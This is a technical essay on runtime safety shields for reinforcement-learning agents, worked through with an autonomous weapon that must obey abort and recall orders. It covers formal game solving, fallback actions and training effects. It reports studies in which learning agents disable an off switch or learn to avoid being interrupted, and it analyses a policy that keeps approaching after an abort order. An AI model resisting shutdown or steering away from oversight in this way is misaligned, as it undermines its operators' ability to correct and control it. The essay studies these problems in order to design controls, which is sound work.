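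$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \,\cup\, (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)).$$

The first part contains the pairs in which the rule is intact. The second contains the pairs in which the model has reached its error state. The controller wins these by default because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the breaches into one error state and all the default wins into one "paradise" state. The tank game then has 602 states, which is six times a hundred plus the two merged states.

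The game has no probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues show how to turn a Markov decision process into such a game by deleting the probabilities and letting the environment choose among the possible outcomes. A rare gust then counts as much as an everyday breeze. This is pessimistic, but it is the natural choice when nobody has the data to estimate the probabilities, and there can't be much data on when headquarters will call off an attack.

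### Working backwards from the breach

Call a state dangerous if the environment can force a breach from it. The software starts with the unsafe states and adds to them in rounds:

$$D_0 = G \setminus F^g, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, g : \exists l \;\, \forall a \;\; \delta(g,l,a) \in D_i \,\},$$

where $G$ is the set of all game states. In words, a state joins the set if the environment can pick some label after which every action leads to a state that is already in the set. The set never shrinks and the game is finite, so at some round nothing new joins. This final set is called a fixpoint, and the states outside it form the winning region $W$.

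Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the rounds with a delivery drone flying near buildings in a southwest wind. The first round marks cells from which the wind can push the drone into a building whichever way it tries to go. The second marks cells from which the wind can force the drone into a cell marked in the first round, and the third marks cells one step further back. In their game the drone moves first and the wind responds, while Alshiekh and colleagues use the reverse order.

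In the water tank, the backward calculation finds danger in some states that look harmless. With the valve open and about three litres left, closing the valve could empty the tank, because the valve must then stay closed for three seconds while up to three litres drain away. The tank might not empty if nobody draws any water, but that isn't guaranteed, so the shield disables the action. It also forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

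The calculation takes time proportional to the number of edges, or possible moves, in the game graph. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) describes the method for games of this general kind. For each state, the software counts the exits not yet known to lead to danger. When it finds that a state is dangerous, it follows the incoming edges backwards and lowers the counters of the states they come from. A state whose counter reaches zero is also dangerous. The software never has to check an edge twice. On an ordinary desktop computer, Alshiekh and colleagues built the tank's shield in under a second and one for a robot on a nine-by-nine grid in 2 seconds.

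Linear time can still be long, because the graph is the product of the map and the automaton for each rule. A recall deadline of 20 steps needs an automaton with 22 states, so on a map of 10,000 cells the game has about 220,000 states with that rule alone. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle environments with billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more.

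### The allowed actions and two proofs

Once the software has $W$, the shield itself is one line:

$$\lambda(g,l) = \{\, a \in A : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}.$$

In game state $g$, after label $l$, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game inside the winning region. It needs no other record of the past, because the rule automaton's part of $g$ already stores the relevant history. Cano Córdoba calls it a classical result that a safety game has at most one such maximally permissive strategy.

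Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield is correct. Whatever the policy does, the sequence of labels and actions obeys the rule as long as the environment fits the model, and the shield always has an action to offer.

1. The game starts in $W$. (If it doesn't, there is no shield.)
2. From any state in $W$, and for any label, at least one action leads back into $W$. Otherwise the backward calculation would have marked that state as dangerous. So the list of allowed actions is never empty.
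3. The policy can only take actions on the list, so the game stays in $W$ for ever.
4. Every state in $W$ is safe, which means that either the rule is intact or the model has already failed. A breach can therefore happen only after the environment has done something that the model excluded.

The proof doesn't mention how the policy works or how well it has learned, which is why the guarantee holds for any neural network.

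The second result is minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks only actions it could not safely allow. Suppose that it blocks action $a$ after some history. Then the environment can force a breach after $a$ using only moves that the model permits, and because the rule is a safety property, the breach comes after finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that also fits the model and the history so far, but in which every finite sequence of labels that the model permits has positive probability. In that environment, allowing $a$ would mean a positive probability of a breach no matter what the policy did later. The history does not reveal which environment is real, so a shield that has to be correct in both must block $a$.

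The shield is therefore minimal only relative to the model. A more precise model might rule out the environment moves in question, and its shield would then allow $a$. The theorem also takes the rule as given, so the shield will enforce a badly chosen rule with the same minimal interference.

### An approach to a target

In this example, an agent is $d$ steps from impact, starting at $d = 10$, and has two actions. *Close* reduces $d$ by one. *Turn* takes the agent away from the target permanently if $d$ is at least 3. When $d$ is 2 or 1, either action reduces $d$ by one. Impact happens in the step that takes $d$ from 1 to 0. An abort order may arrive in any step, and the agent sees it before acting.

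The obvious rule is that there must be no impact after any order:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{order} \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{impact}).$$

The automaton has three states: Free (no order yet), Held (an order has arrived) and Breach. The game has 23 states. Twenty of them pair one of the ten distances with Free or Held, and the other three are Away, Struck (an impact with no order before it) and Breach. The backward calculation takes three rounds.

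| Round | States that join the dangerous set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Breach | The rule is already broken |
| 1 | $d = 1$, Free and Held | Impact follows whatever the agent does; if no order has come yet, the environment sends one now |
| 2 | $d = 2$, Free and Held | Both actions lead to $d = 1$ |
| 3 | None | At $d = 3$ the agent can still turn |

The winning region therefore contains no state with $d$ below 3, except the two in which the approach has ended safely. At $d = 3$, closing would leave the region, so the shield allows only *turn*. It does this even if no abort order has arrived, so the agent never attacks.

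The calculation is correct. The environment player decides when orders arrive, so the game in effect treats headquarters as an opponent that can send an order at the worst possible moment. The weapon cannot obey an order that arrives at $d = 2$, but the rule still covers that order, so the only way to keep the rule is never to reach $d = 2$.

A usable rule has to leave out the orders that come too late:

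$$\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{order} \wedge d \ge 3) \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{impact}\big).$$

Now the automaton moves from Free to Held only if an order arrives while $d$ is at least 3. With Held, the first round adds $d = 1$, the second adds $d = 2$, and the third adds nothing. The same distances with Free are safe, because an order that arrives at those distances no longer counts. The two shields compare as follows.

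| Situation | No impact after any order | No impact after an order seen at $d \ge 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d \ge 4$, with or without an order | Close or turn | Close or turn |
| $d = 3$, no order so far | Turn only | Close or turn |
| $d = 3$, order now or earlier | Turn only | Turn only |
| $d = 2$ or $1$, no order before the commit point | Never reached | Impact follows; the shield blocks nothing |

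The second rule lets the agent attack and explicitly states the commit point, the step at $d = 3$, so a commander or a lawyer can read it there. If an abort order arrives in that step, the shield makes the agent turn away, but an order that arrives one step later is too late to stop the attack. A delay on the radio link would move the commit point further from the target.

The software can compute the number 3, so the drafter doesn't have to rely on intuition. It first solves a simpler game that has no orders and whose only rule is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{impact}$. The smallest $d$ in that game's winning region is the last distance at which the agent can still avoid impact, and the drafter copies it into the real rule.

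It is worth getting this number from the software, because one of the two possible errors is much harder to notice than the other. If the drafter writes 2 by mistake, the rule covers an order at $d = 2$, which the agent cannot obey, so the shield keeps the agent from ever attacking. The first simulated mission would surely reveal this. If the drafter writes 4, the agent attacks normally and obeys every order that arrives at $d = 4$ or earlier. But if an order comes at $d = 3$, when there is still time to turn, the shield lets the agent carry on. A tester would find this fault only by sending an order in exactly that step.

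Another way to let the agent attack is to keep the first rule but change the model to assume that orders never arrive below $d = 3$. The shield would then allow the same actions as it does under the second rule. If an order does arrive at $d = 2$, however, the model has failed and the game counts the impact as a default win. The result proved is therefore still "no impact after any order", and the exception appears in a list of assumptions. Few commanders will ever look at that list, so it is better to put the exception in the rule.

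### Closing in after the order

If an order arrives at $d = 10$, under both rules the shield still allows *close* at every distance from 10 down to 4. The policy can therefore take seven more steps toward the target before the shield forces it to turn at $d = 3$, although most people would expect the agent to turn away when the order arrives.

This follows from minimal interference. None of those seven steps makes a breach unavoidable, so the shield does not block them. A policy trained to hit targets may well use all seven, particularly if the rule includes a rearm order, because an agent that has kept closing is better placed to attack if that order comes. The theorem guarantees the policy as much freedom as the rule permits, which is probably more than a commander who has just called off an attack wants it to have.

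Turning at the last possible moment also leaves no margin for error, so if the model is wrong by a single step, the agent hits the target. People near the target cannot tell that the approaching weapon will turn.

The remedy is to ask for withdrawal in the rule itself:

$$\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{order} \wedge d \ge 3) \rightarrow \mathit{turn}\big).$$

After an order at $d = 10$ the only allowed action is now *turn*, so a mistaken order ends the attack at once, with no chance to correct it. If the agent had a third action that held its distance, such as circling, the drafter could forbid only *close* while the order stands. Headquarters would then have time to reconsider without the weapon getting any nearer. The mathematics doesn't determine which rule is right, but the drafter can't avoid the choice, because writing only "no impact" selects the last-moment turn.

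### How far a recall deadline lets the agent go

For a recall order with a deadline, the backward calculation limits how far the agent can go from home. Suppose the agent moves one cell per step and must be home within $k = 20$ steps of a recall. Let $x$ be its distance from home in cells, and $r$ the number of steps left once a recall has arrived. The unsafe states are those with $r = 0$ and $x > 0$. The first round adds the states with $r = 1$ and $x > 1$, the second adds those with $r = 2$ and $x > 2$, and so on, until $(x, r)$ is dangerous whenever $x > r$.

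If nobody has recalled the agent, the environment can still recall it in the next step and start the countdown at 20. Every cell beyond 20 is therefore dangerous as well, and the shield blocks the move from cell 20 to cell 21 even though no recall order has been given.

If the model includes a headwind that can cut the agent's speed by up to half, the agent can be sure of covering only 10 cells in 20 steps, so the shield stops it at cell 10, even on calm days. In open country, this reduces the area it can reach to about a quarter. The limit is the deadline multiplied by the slowest homeward speed the model allows, so to restore the full 20 cells, a drafter must either double the deadline or show that such a wind cannot occur. If the model puts no limit on the wind, a gale could hold the agent still forever, so the winning region shrinks to home itself and the agent can never leave.

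Like the circling aircraft in the previous section, the agent need not turn for home at once. Suppose the agent is at cell 5 in the calm model when the order arrives. It has 20 steps to get home and needs only 5, so it can first fly seven cells further out, reaching cell 12 with 13 steps left. The shield doesn't stop it from flying outward until that point. The earlier rule, which requires every step to bring the weapon closer to home, would forbid this.

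*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) includes a rule of this form in its case study of a drone surveillance mission. Once the aircraft's battery is low, it must reach its landing site within 10 time steps. Replacing "battery low" with "recall received" gives a recall deadline, although a low battery is much easier to predict than a recall order.

### Rules that no shield can keep

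Under the rule against impact after any order, the agent never attacks, but a shield exists and the rule holds. If a commander adds a second rule, that the agent must strike within 15 steps unless an order arrives, no shield exists. The environment can force a violation by withholding the order until the agent reaches $d = 2$. If the agent goes that far, the order comes too late to prevent impact, which breaks the first rule. If it turns away earlier, no order arrives, and it breaks the second rule when the 15 steps run out.

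Such a plan exists for every failure of this kind. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives the underlying theorem that every starting position in a finite game of this type is a win for one player or the other. So if the controller cannot guarantee the rule, the environment can force a breach, and the software can print the plan for doing so. A message such as "an order arrives at $d = 2$" is much more helpful to the people who wrote the rules than "unrealizable".

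For larger sets of rules, the plan itself may be hard to follow. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) find that shields for continuous quantities such as position and speed are often unrealizable because the rules contradict one another. Their method unrolls the temporal formulas over a number of steps and looks for a simple explanation of the conflict.

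Testing is a poor substitute for this check. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the two on nine configurations of its requirements, with 500 test episodes for each. The shield ran out of permissible actions in 336 episodes of one configuration but in only 6 of another. A developer who ran 50 episodes of the latter would more likely than not have seen no failures. A contradiction between a recall order and a geofence could likewise stay hidden through many trial flights.

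When no safe action exists, Könighofer and colleagues recommend relaxing the requirement where possible. The rule with $d \ge 3$ does this by dropping the orders that are impossible to obey and keeping all the others. The alternative is to handle the problem at runtime. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, which works with probabilities of a breach, allows the least risky actions when none is acceptable. At $d = 2$ with an order outstanding, both actions lead to certain impact, so they are equally risky and the toolkit would allow both. This is reasonable for software that must output something, but it doesn't help the person who sent the order.

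### Handing control back

Two refinements of the basic shield might seem to help here. Both concern what happens after the shield overrides the system it guards.

Bloem and colleagues introduced *k-stabilizing* shields in their original work on circuits. After an error, such a shield may depart from the system's own outputs for at most $k$ steps in a row, and must then hand back control. If a second error occurs during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rule but no longer limits how long its departures last.

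Humphrey and colleagues found that no such shield exists for their surveillance drone, for any $k$. In their example, an operator wants the drone to watch a place inside a restricted zone, so the automatic planner commands it to loiter there. A rule allows at most two steps in the zone, so the shield sends the drone out to a neighbouring waypoint. But the planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone had stayed. Its next waypoint can't be reached directly from the drone's actual position, so the shield has to change that command too, and the drone may lag behind the plan indefinitely.

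When the *admissible* shield can guarantee to hand back control within a fixed number of steps, it does so in the fewest steps possible. Otherwise, it chooses the correction that would end soonest if the planner cooperated, for instance by ordering the drone to wait until the planner catches up. It also tolerates further errors while recovering.

This takes some extra computation. After a correction, the shield cannot determine which of the permitted outputs the planner should have produced, so it tracks every rule state that those outputs could have led to. An automaton with $n$ states has $2^n$ sets of states, so the amount of computation can grow exponentially with $n$.

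How much of this matters for an abort order depends on the controller. A learned policy that reads the weapon's true position at every step does not fall behind as the planner did, and blocking a release takes only one step. A weapon that follows stored waypoints could have the same problem as the drone after a recall. A quick handover after an abort order may also be undesirable, because it returns control to the policy that was attacking.

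Neither kind of shield can enforce a rule that is impossible to satisfy. Both must satisfy the rule at every step before optimizing how soon they stop intervening, so at $d = 2$, with an abort order outstanding, they can do no more than the basic shield.

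## Replacing blocked actions, and the effect on the learned policy

A pre-shield and a post-shield enforce the rule equally well, but they differ in what the weapon does after the shield stops an attack and in what the policy learns from it.

### The two arrangements step by step

In Alshiekh and colleagues' design, a step with a pre-shield runs as follows:

1. The shield reads the current label.
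2. It combines the label with its own state, which tracks the rule and the model, and returns every action that stays inside the winning region.
3. The policy picks an action from this list, and the machine carries it out.
4. The shield reads which action the policy picked and updates its own state.

The list usually takes the form of a mask, with a 1 for each allowed action and a 0 for each blocked one. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm, the network gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities. With a mask $m$ the formula becomes

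$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m_a\, e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b\, e^{z_b}},$$

so a blocked action has a probability of exactly zero and the others keep their relative odds. In deep Q-learning the network instead estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the allowed action with the highest value. Könighofer and colleagues report that both algorithms have masked versions, which makes a pre-shield simple to add. Without a masked version it can be difficult.

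A post-shield reads the label $l$ and the action $a$ that the policy has already chosen, and returns a single action:

$$\lambda(g,l,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta(g,l,a) \in W, \\ a' & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a'$ is some fixed action that is safe in game state $g$ after label $l$. The shield then updates its own state with the action it let through. Since it needs only the policy's output, it works with any learner, and even with a finished policy that has stopped learning.

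The policy can also output a ranked list of actions. The shield selects the first safe one, and chooses an action outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues recommend this because a replacement close to the agent's preference disturbs learning less.

Replacing a blocked action with the policy's next choice is sensible for a delivery drone, but much less so for a weapon under an abort order. The policy was trained to hit targets, so its second choice is likely to be the most aggressive action the rule still permits. If the policy ranks *release* first and *designate* second, and the drafter has forbidden only *release*, the weapon will mark the target for somebody else. A pre-shield has the same weakness, because the policy chooses from whatever the mask leaves. To get a withdrawal, the drafter must either write it into the rule or use a post-shield whose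 replacements don't come from the policy.

### Choosing the fallback action

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose the fallback action. It suggests a fixed action such as braking or a "no-op" (doing nothing), the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value.

Doing nothing is a dangerous fallback for a moving agent. In the approach example, an agent that receives no command to turn keeps approaching, so at $d = 3$ the shield must block "do nothing". A fallback action must therefore pass the same test as any other action and lead back into the winning region.

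An aborting weapon has four obvious candidates for the replacement action. No published test compares them, so what follows is reasoned from the rules and the game.

| Fallback | What it achieves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Withholds the release and leaves the flying to the policy | Useless if the weapon is itself the munition |
| Turn away | Takes the weapon away from the commit point | Has no destination, and may lead towards a geofence or another aircraft |
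| Loiter | Leaves time to correct a mistaken order | Burns fuel, and can put home out of reach of a recall deadline |
| Return | Carries out a recall | Needs a safe route, and gives up the attack even if the order was a mistake |

No single fallback action is safe in every state. A drafter can rank several, such as return, then loiter, then turn away, and have the shield take the first that is safe. Every state in the winning region has at least one safe action, but that action may not be on the list. Before launch, software can check that the list includes a safe action for every state in the winning region where the shield might block something.

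A replacement also lasts only one step. Suppose that turning moved the agent back by one step instead of taking it away for good. A policy trained to attack would close from $d = 4$ to $d = 3$, and the shield would turn it back to $d = 4$. The weapon would hover at its commit point until the order was lifted or the fuel ran out, even though the shield was working correctly. A fallback that keeps control until a rearm order arrives would prevent this, but it would interfere more than the rule requires.

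### Crediting a blocked action

A post-shield complicates training. Suppose an agent at $d = 3$ with an order outstanding chooses *close*, the shield substitutes *turn*, and the environment returns a reward. The reward results from turning, so the learner can use it to update its estimate for *turn*. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to update the estimate for *close* as well.

One option is to penalize the blocked action. With the scores from the opening section, 10 for a completed attack and 0 for breaking off, a penalty of 1 would put *close* at −1 and *turn* at 0. The policy should then learn to turn without help, and without ever breaking the rule during training. But Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still include unsafe actions. The agent receives the penalty only in states it visits, and a neural network generalizes from those to the rest. If most of its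 training approaches involved no abort order, the most similar state may well be one in which closing earned 10 points.

The other option is to give the blocked action the reward of its replacement. *Close* and *turn* are then both worth 0, so training favors neither. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that an optimal policy may now include unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Without the shield, an agent that broke ties at random would attack half the time.

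So the shield has to stay on after training under both rules.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield chose. If the learner updates only that action's estimate, its estimate for *close* in that state keeps its initial value or drifts with the network's other estimates, because the agent never takes that action there. The same is true of actions that a pre-shield masks, so policies trained in either way also need the shield.

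### The 2018 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four problems, all tiny by current standards. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls or a moving opponent. The 9×9 grid also had four bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shield for the other grid, which was 15×9, took 0.6 seconds to compute. The robot learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each pair of state and action.

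The experiment on the 9×9 board compared an ordinary unshielded learner, an unshielded learner with a large penalty for unsafe actions, and a learner that gave a post-shield a ranked list of three actions and was penalized for corrected ones. Only the learner with the large penalty failed to reach the best reward. A plausible reason is that a large penalty teaches the robot to avoid useful squares near a hazard, even though a shield would let it cross them.

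Penalties did not help on the 15×9 board either, even with a shield. Of the shielded learners, only the one that listed three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path. Part of its advantage may come from extra updates, since it can revise up to four estimates at once when the shield blocks its choice.

In the driving task, a car learned to go clockwise around a block in an area of 480×480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which walls were within 60 pixels of the car. The unshielded car, trained with a deep Q-network, was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The car with a post-shield and no penalties never crashed and learned faster.

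In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield enforced two rules. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield prevented every breach and made no difference to the score. It took its inputs directly from the simulator, while the learner received only the screen image. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

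### Training with a shield and then removing it

Newer comparisons support the same conclusion. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* trains agents with PPO and averages five runs for each setting. On a board with slippery tiles beside lava, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. On a board with a patrolling adversary, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary.

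Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, went further and switched the shield off. They trained an agent on six grid tasks in which it sees only part of its situation. They used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that adjusts the policy directly towards choices that led to high returns. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation in training runs of 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks.

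| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield suddenly undid much of the benefit, because the agent had relied on it and never learned which actions to avoid. In the gradual version, Carr and colleagues applied the shield with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally took unsafe actions and learned from the negative reward. They claim in the abstract that such agents "remain safe after initial learning", which is too strong for a policy that still commits violations.

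The result from gradually removing the shield is impressive, but it depends on a reward that already favours safety. In two of the tasks, the agent loses 1,000 points if it gets caught or hits a trap. A weapon's reward favours completing the attack, so gradually removing its shield would teach it to obey only if the developer also penalized attacks carried out after an abort order. The weapon would have to carry out such attacks during training to learn from the penalty, so the method could be used only in simulation.

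A shield doesn't always improve performance on the task. In Evade, where the agent must reach an exit while a faster robot hunts it, the shield hardly changed the agent's reward because the actions it blocked rarely led to capture. If abort orders arrived in very few training runs, disobeying them would likewise have little effect on the average reward, which would then be a poor measure of whether the policy obeys them.

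### When learning still converges

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that blocking actions does not stop a learner from settling on a good policy. The shield and the original Markov decision process together form a larger Markov decision process, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state. In this larger process, unsafe actions are either missing or have the same effect as the actions that replace them. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes therefore converges on this one too.

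The argument requires the learner to see the shield's state as well as the environment's. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the post-shield as something the agent need not know about, but their convergence proof generally requires the agent to see the shield's state. They allow an exception for rules that concern only the current step, provided the current label also determines the state of the model. The latch for abort orders does not qualify, since it has to remember whether an order is in force. For a policy that cannot tell Free from Held, *close* would sometimes close and sometimes turn under identical sensor readings.

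The way the shield responds must also stay the same over time. If no action on the ranked list is safe, the shield may pick a replacement at random, but the probabilities must stay fixed. Shields that repair their own rules during operation, such as the one by Georgescu and colleagues, break this condition until they stop changing.

Even where it holds, the argument does not apply to algorithms without a convergence guarantee, which include most deep reinforcement learning algorithms. When the learner does converge, it converges to the best policy for the environment with the shield in place.

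### Interruptions that bias the learner

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how human interventions during training change what an agent learns. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, for a reward of 0. These interventions lower the average reward for the outdoor job to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

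They model an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When an order applies in state $s$, which the function $I(s)$ indicates, the agent follows an interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ with probability $\theta_t$ and its own policy $\pi$ otherwise:

$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

A post-shield with a fixed fallback is an interruption scheme in which the fallback is the interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that this scheme makes any policy interruptible. *Safe* interruptibility is stronger because it requires the agent to learn, despite the interruptions, a policy that would be optimal if none ever occurred again.

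Whether a learner has this property depends on its update. Q-learning moves its estimate for the last action towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

which assumes that the agent will take its best action next. Sarsa, an otherwise similar algorithm, moves towards

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action that the agent really took next. If an interruption forced that action, its bad result lowers the value of the state where it happened, and then the value of whatever led there.

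Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of 0.5. An agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, or visit a second state and earn 1 per step, worth 2. Interruptions in the second state force it to take an action that earns nothing. If they succeed at least half the time, the plan to visit that state is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns the plan worth 2. Drawing $a_{t+1}$ in the update from the agent's own policy, instead of using the forced action, is a small change that fixes Sarsa.

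The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so $\theta_t$ must stay below 1 during learning and approach 1 only in the limit. The schedule $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log t$ works. After a million steps, an agent on this schedule would still ignore an order in about 7% of the steps where the order applied. A shield that enforces every order from the start does not meet the proof's exploration requirement.

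*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an algorithm's response to changes in its actions depends on whether the quantity it optimizes includes those changes. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, take full account of the changes. Q-learning ignores interruptions, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, attributes this to Q-learning being "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. But the corrected version of Sarsa also ignores interruptions, even though it is on-policy.

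"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" tests learning algorithms on a grid where a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to disable it. In a second task, the agent passes a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes its later movements erratic. Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. Both orders and damage may change a weapon's actions, so a learner that ignores such changes could be helpful when the cause is an order but harmful when it is damage.

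### Neutral aborts and ineffective disobedience

Convergence in Alshiekh and colleagues' sense differs from safe interruptibility because the learner finds the best policy for a world in which the shield intervenes, rather than for one in which it never does.

Suppose a weapon can approach by route A, where a completed attack scores 10 but an abort order arrives in half the runs, or by route B, where an attack scores 8 and no abort order ever arrives. If an aborted attack scores 0, a shield that enforces the orders lowers route A's average from 10 to 5, so the weapon learns to take route B. It would obey every order it received on either route, but it has learned to prefer the one where none arrive. This matters most if the weapon's behaviour affects whether orders reach it.

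The usual ways of training with a shield produce the second policy. Both of Alshiekh and colleagues' crediting rules update the action that the policy proposed, and Langlois and Everitt show that this makes the intervention part of the environment, so that even Q-learning adapts to it. A penalty strengthens the effect, because every order that blocks an action then lowers the reward. Masked PPO and REINFORCE learn from returns that already reflect the attacks the shield blocked. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all such methods can easily be fixed. With these training methods, the shield still prevents the policy from carrying out an attack after an abort order, but the order affects what the policy learns.

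Neutral training seems possible with Q-learning if the policy cannot see the order, the learner updates only the action that the weapon carried out, and the reward does not depend on orders. The agent then learns the value of closing from runs without an order, and an override does not change that estimate. This is an inference from Langlois and Everitt's theorem, assuming that orders do not change how the weapon moves or is scored, and the design is untested.

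A simpler route is to train the policy without any orders, freeze it, and then attach a post-shield. Orseau and Armstrong note that the problem of bias arises when an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it. But an override may put the frozen policy in situations it rarely met in training, such as flying away from a target with the munition still aboard. The shield still enforces the rule there, but the policy may fly badly. Starting some simulated training runs from such situations would give the policy practice without giving it any information about orders.

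The objection to both designs is that the policy never learns to cooperate. It keeps proposing the attack while the order stands, so if the shield fails, the weapon attacks. Carr and colleagues report 5 violations after learning instead of 1,023, which suggests that a policy with the right training could be a useful second line of defence. But that policy would also have learned how much reward it loses when it receives an order. Since the shield has to stay on in either case, the neutral policy is probably better if the weapon can influence whether it receives orders, and the cooperative one if it cannot.

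## Risk thresholds and how small risks add up

An absolute guarantee depends on the machine doing what the shield commands. Suppose that in the approach example the *turn* command sometimes fails, and a failed turn leaves the agent one step closer to the target. The environment player can then make every turn fail, so every distance becomes dangerous and no shield exists. The same problem arises with a radio that might lose every message or a sensor that might always misread.

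Könighofer and colleagues argue that leaving such failures out of the model is too optimistic, while assuming that sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. Designers can instead give each failure a probability and keep the chance of a breach low. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues built shields this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020).

### From the worst case to a probability

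Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of a breach within $h$ steps that the agent can achieve from state $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For any other state, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_h(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The risk of an action is the same sum without the minimum:

$$\mathrm{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The shield allows $a$ if this risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The calculation still works backwards from the breach, but it averages over the possible outcomes, whereas the adversarial game used the worst one. Its running time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon $h$.

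Suppose that an abort order is in force and each turn works with probability 0.99, independently of earlier attempts. At $d = 2$ impact is certain, which gives these risks for a long enough horizon:

| Distance | Risk of turning | Risk of closing |
|---|---|---|
| $d = 5$ | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| $d = 4$ | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| $d = 3$ | 0.01 | 1 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the shield makes the agent turn at $d = 4$, one step earlier than it would with perfect steering. The extra step allows a second attempt, which helps only if the failures are independent. A broken rudder fails on every attempt, so the model needs a separate state for it, and then there may be no distance that is enough.

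The commit point is also less sharp than before. An abort order works with probability 0.9999 if it arrives at $d = 4$ and 0.99 if it arrives at $d = 3$, so the drafter has to decide which of these cases the rule covers.

If the turn at $d = 4$ fails, the agent reaches $d = 3$, where neither action meets the threshold. TEMPESTPY, the toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, then falls back on the least risky action, which is to turn. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead allows any action whose risk is close enough to the lowest.

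Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold so that the shield always leaves at least one action available. It allows $a$ if $\delta \cdot \mathrm{risk}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \mathrm{risk}(s,a')$, which the safest action always satisfies. This works badly in the approach example, where closing is a hundred times as risky as turning at every distance in the table. If $\delta$ is above 0.01, the shield forces a turn however far away the target is. If $\delta$ is 0.01 or less, it allows the agent to close at $d = 3$, after which impact is certain. An absolute threshold is better for an abort order.

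Abort orders must be modelled differently from failures, because nobody knows the probability that headquarters will call off an attack. TEMPESTPY also accepts stochastic multiplayer games, in which some moves are random and an adversary chooses others, and it computes the risk for the adversary's worst behaviour. A drafter can therefore model the timing of orders as the adversary's choice and failures as random events.

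### How far ahead to look

An event with a small, constant chance at each step will eventually happen with probability 1. Without a horizon, a probabilistic shield may therefore be almost as strict as an absolute one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the mission time, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

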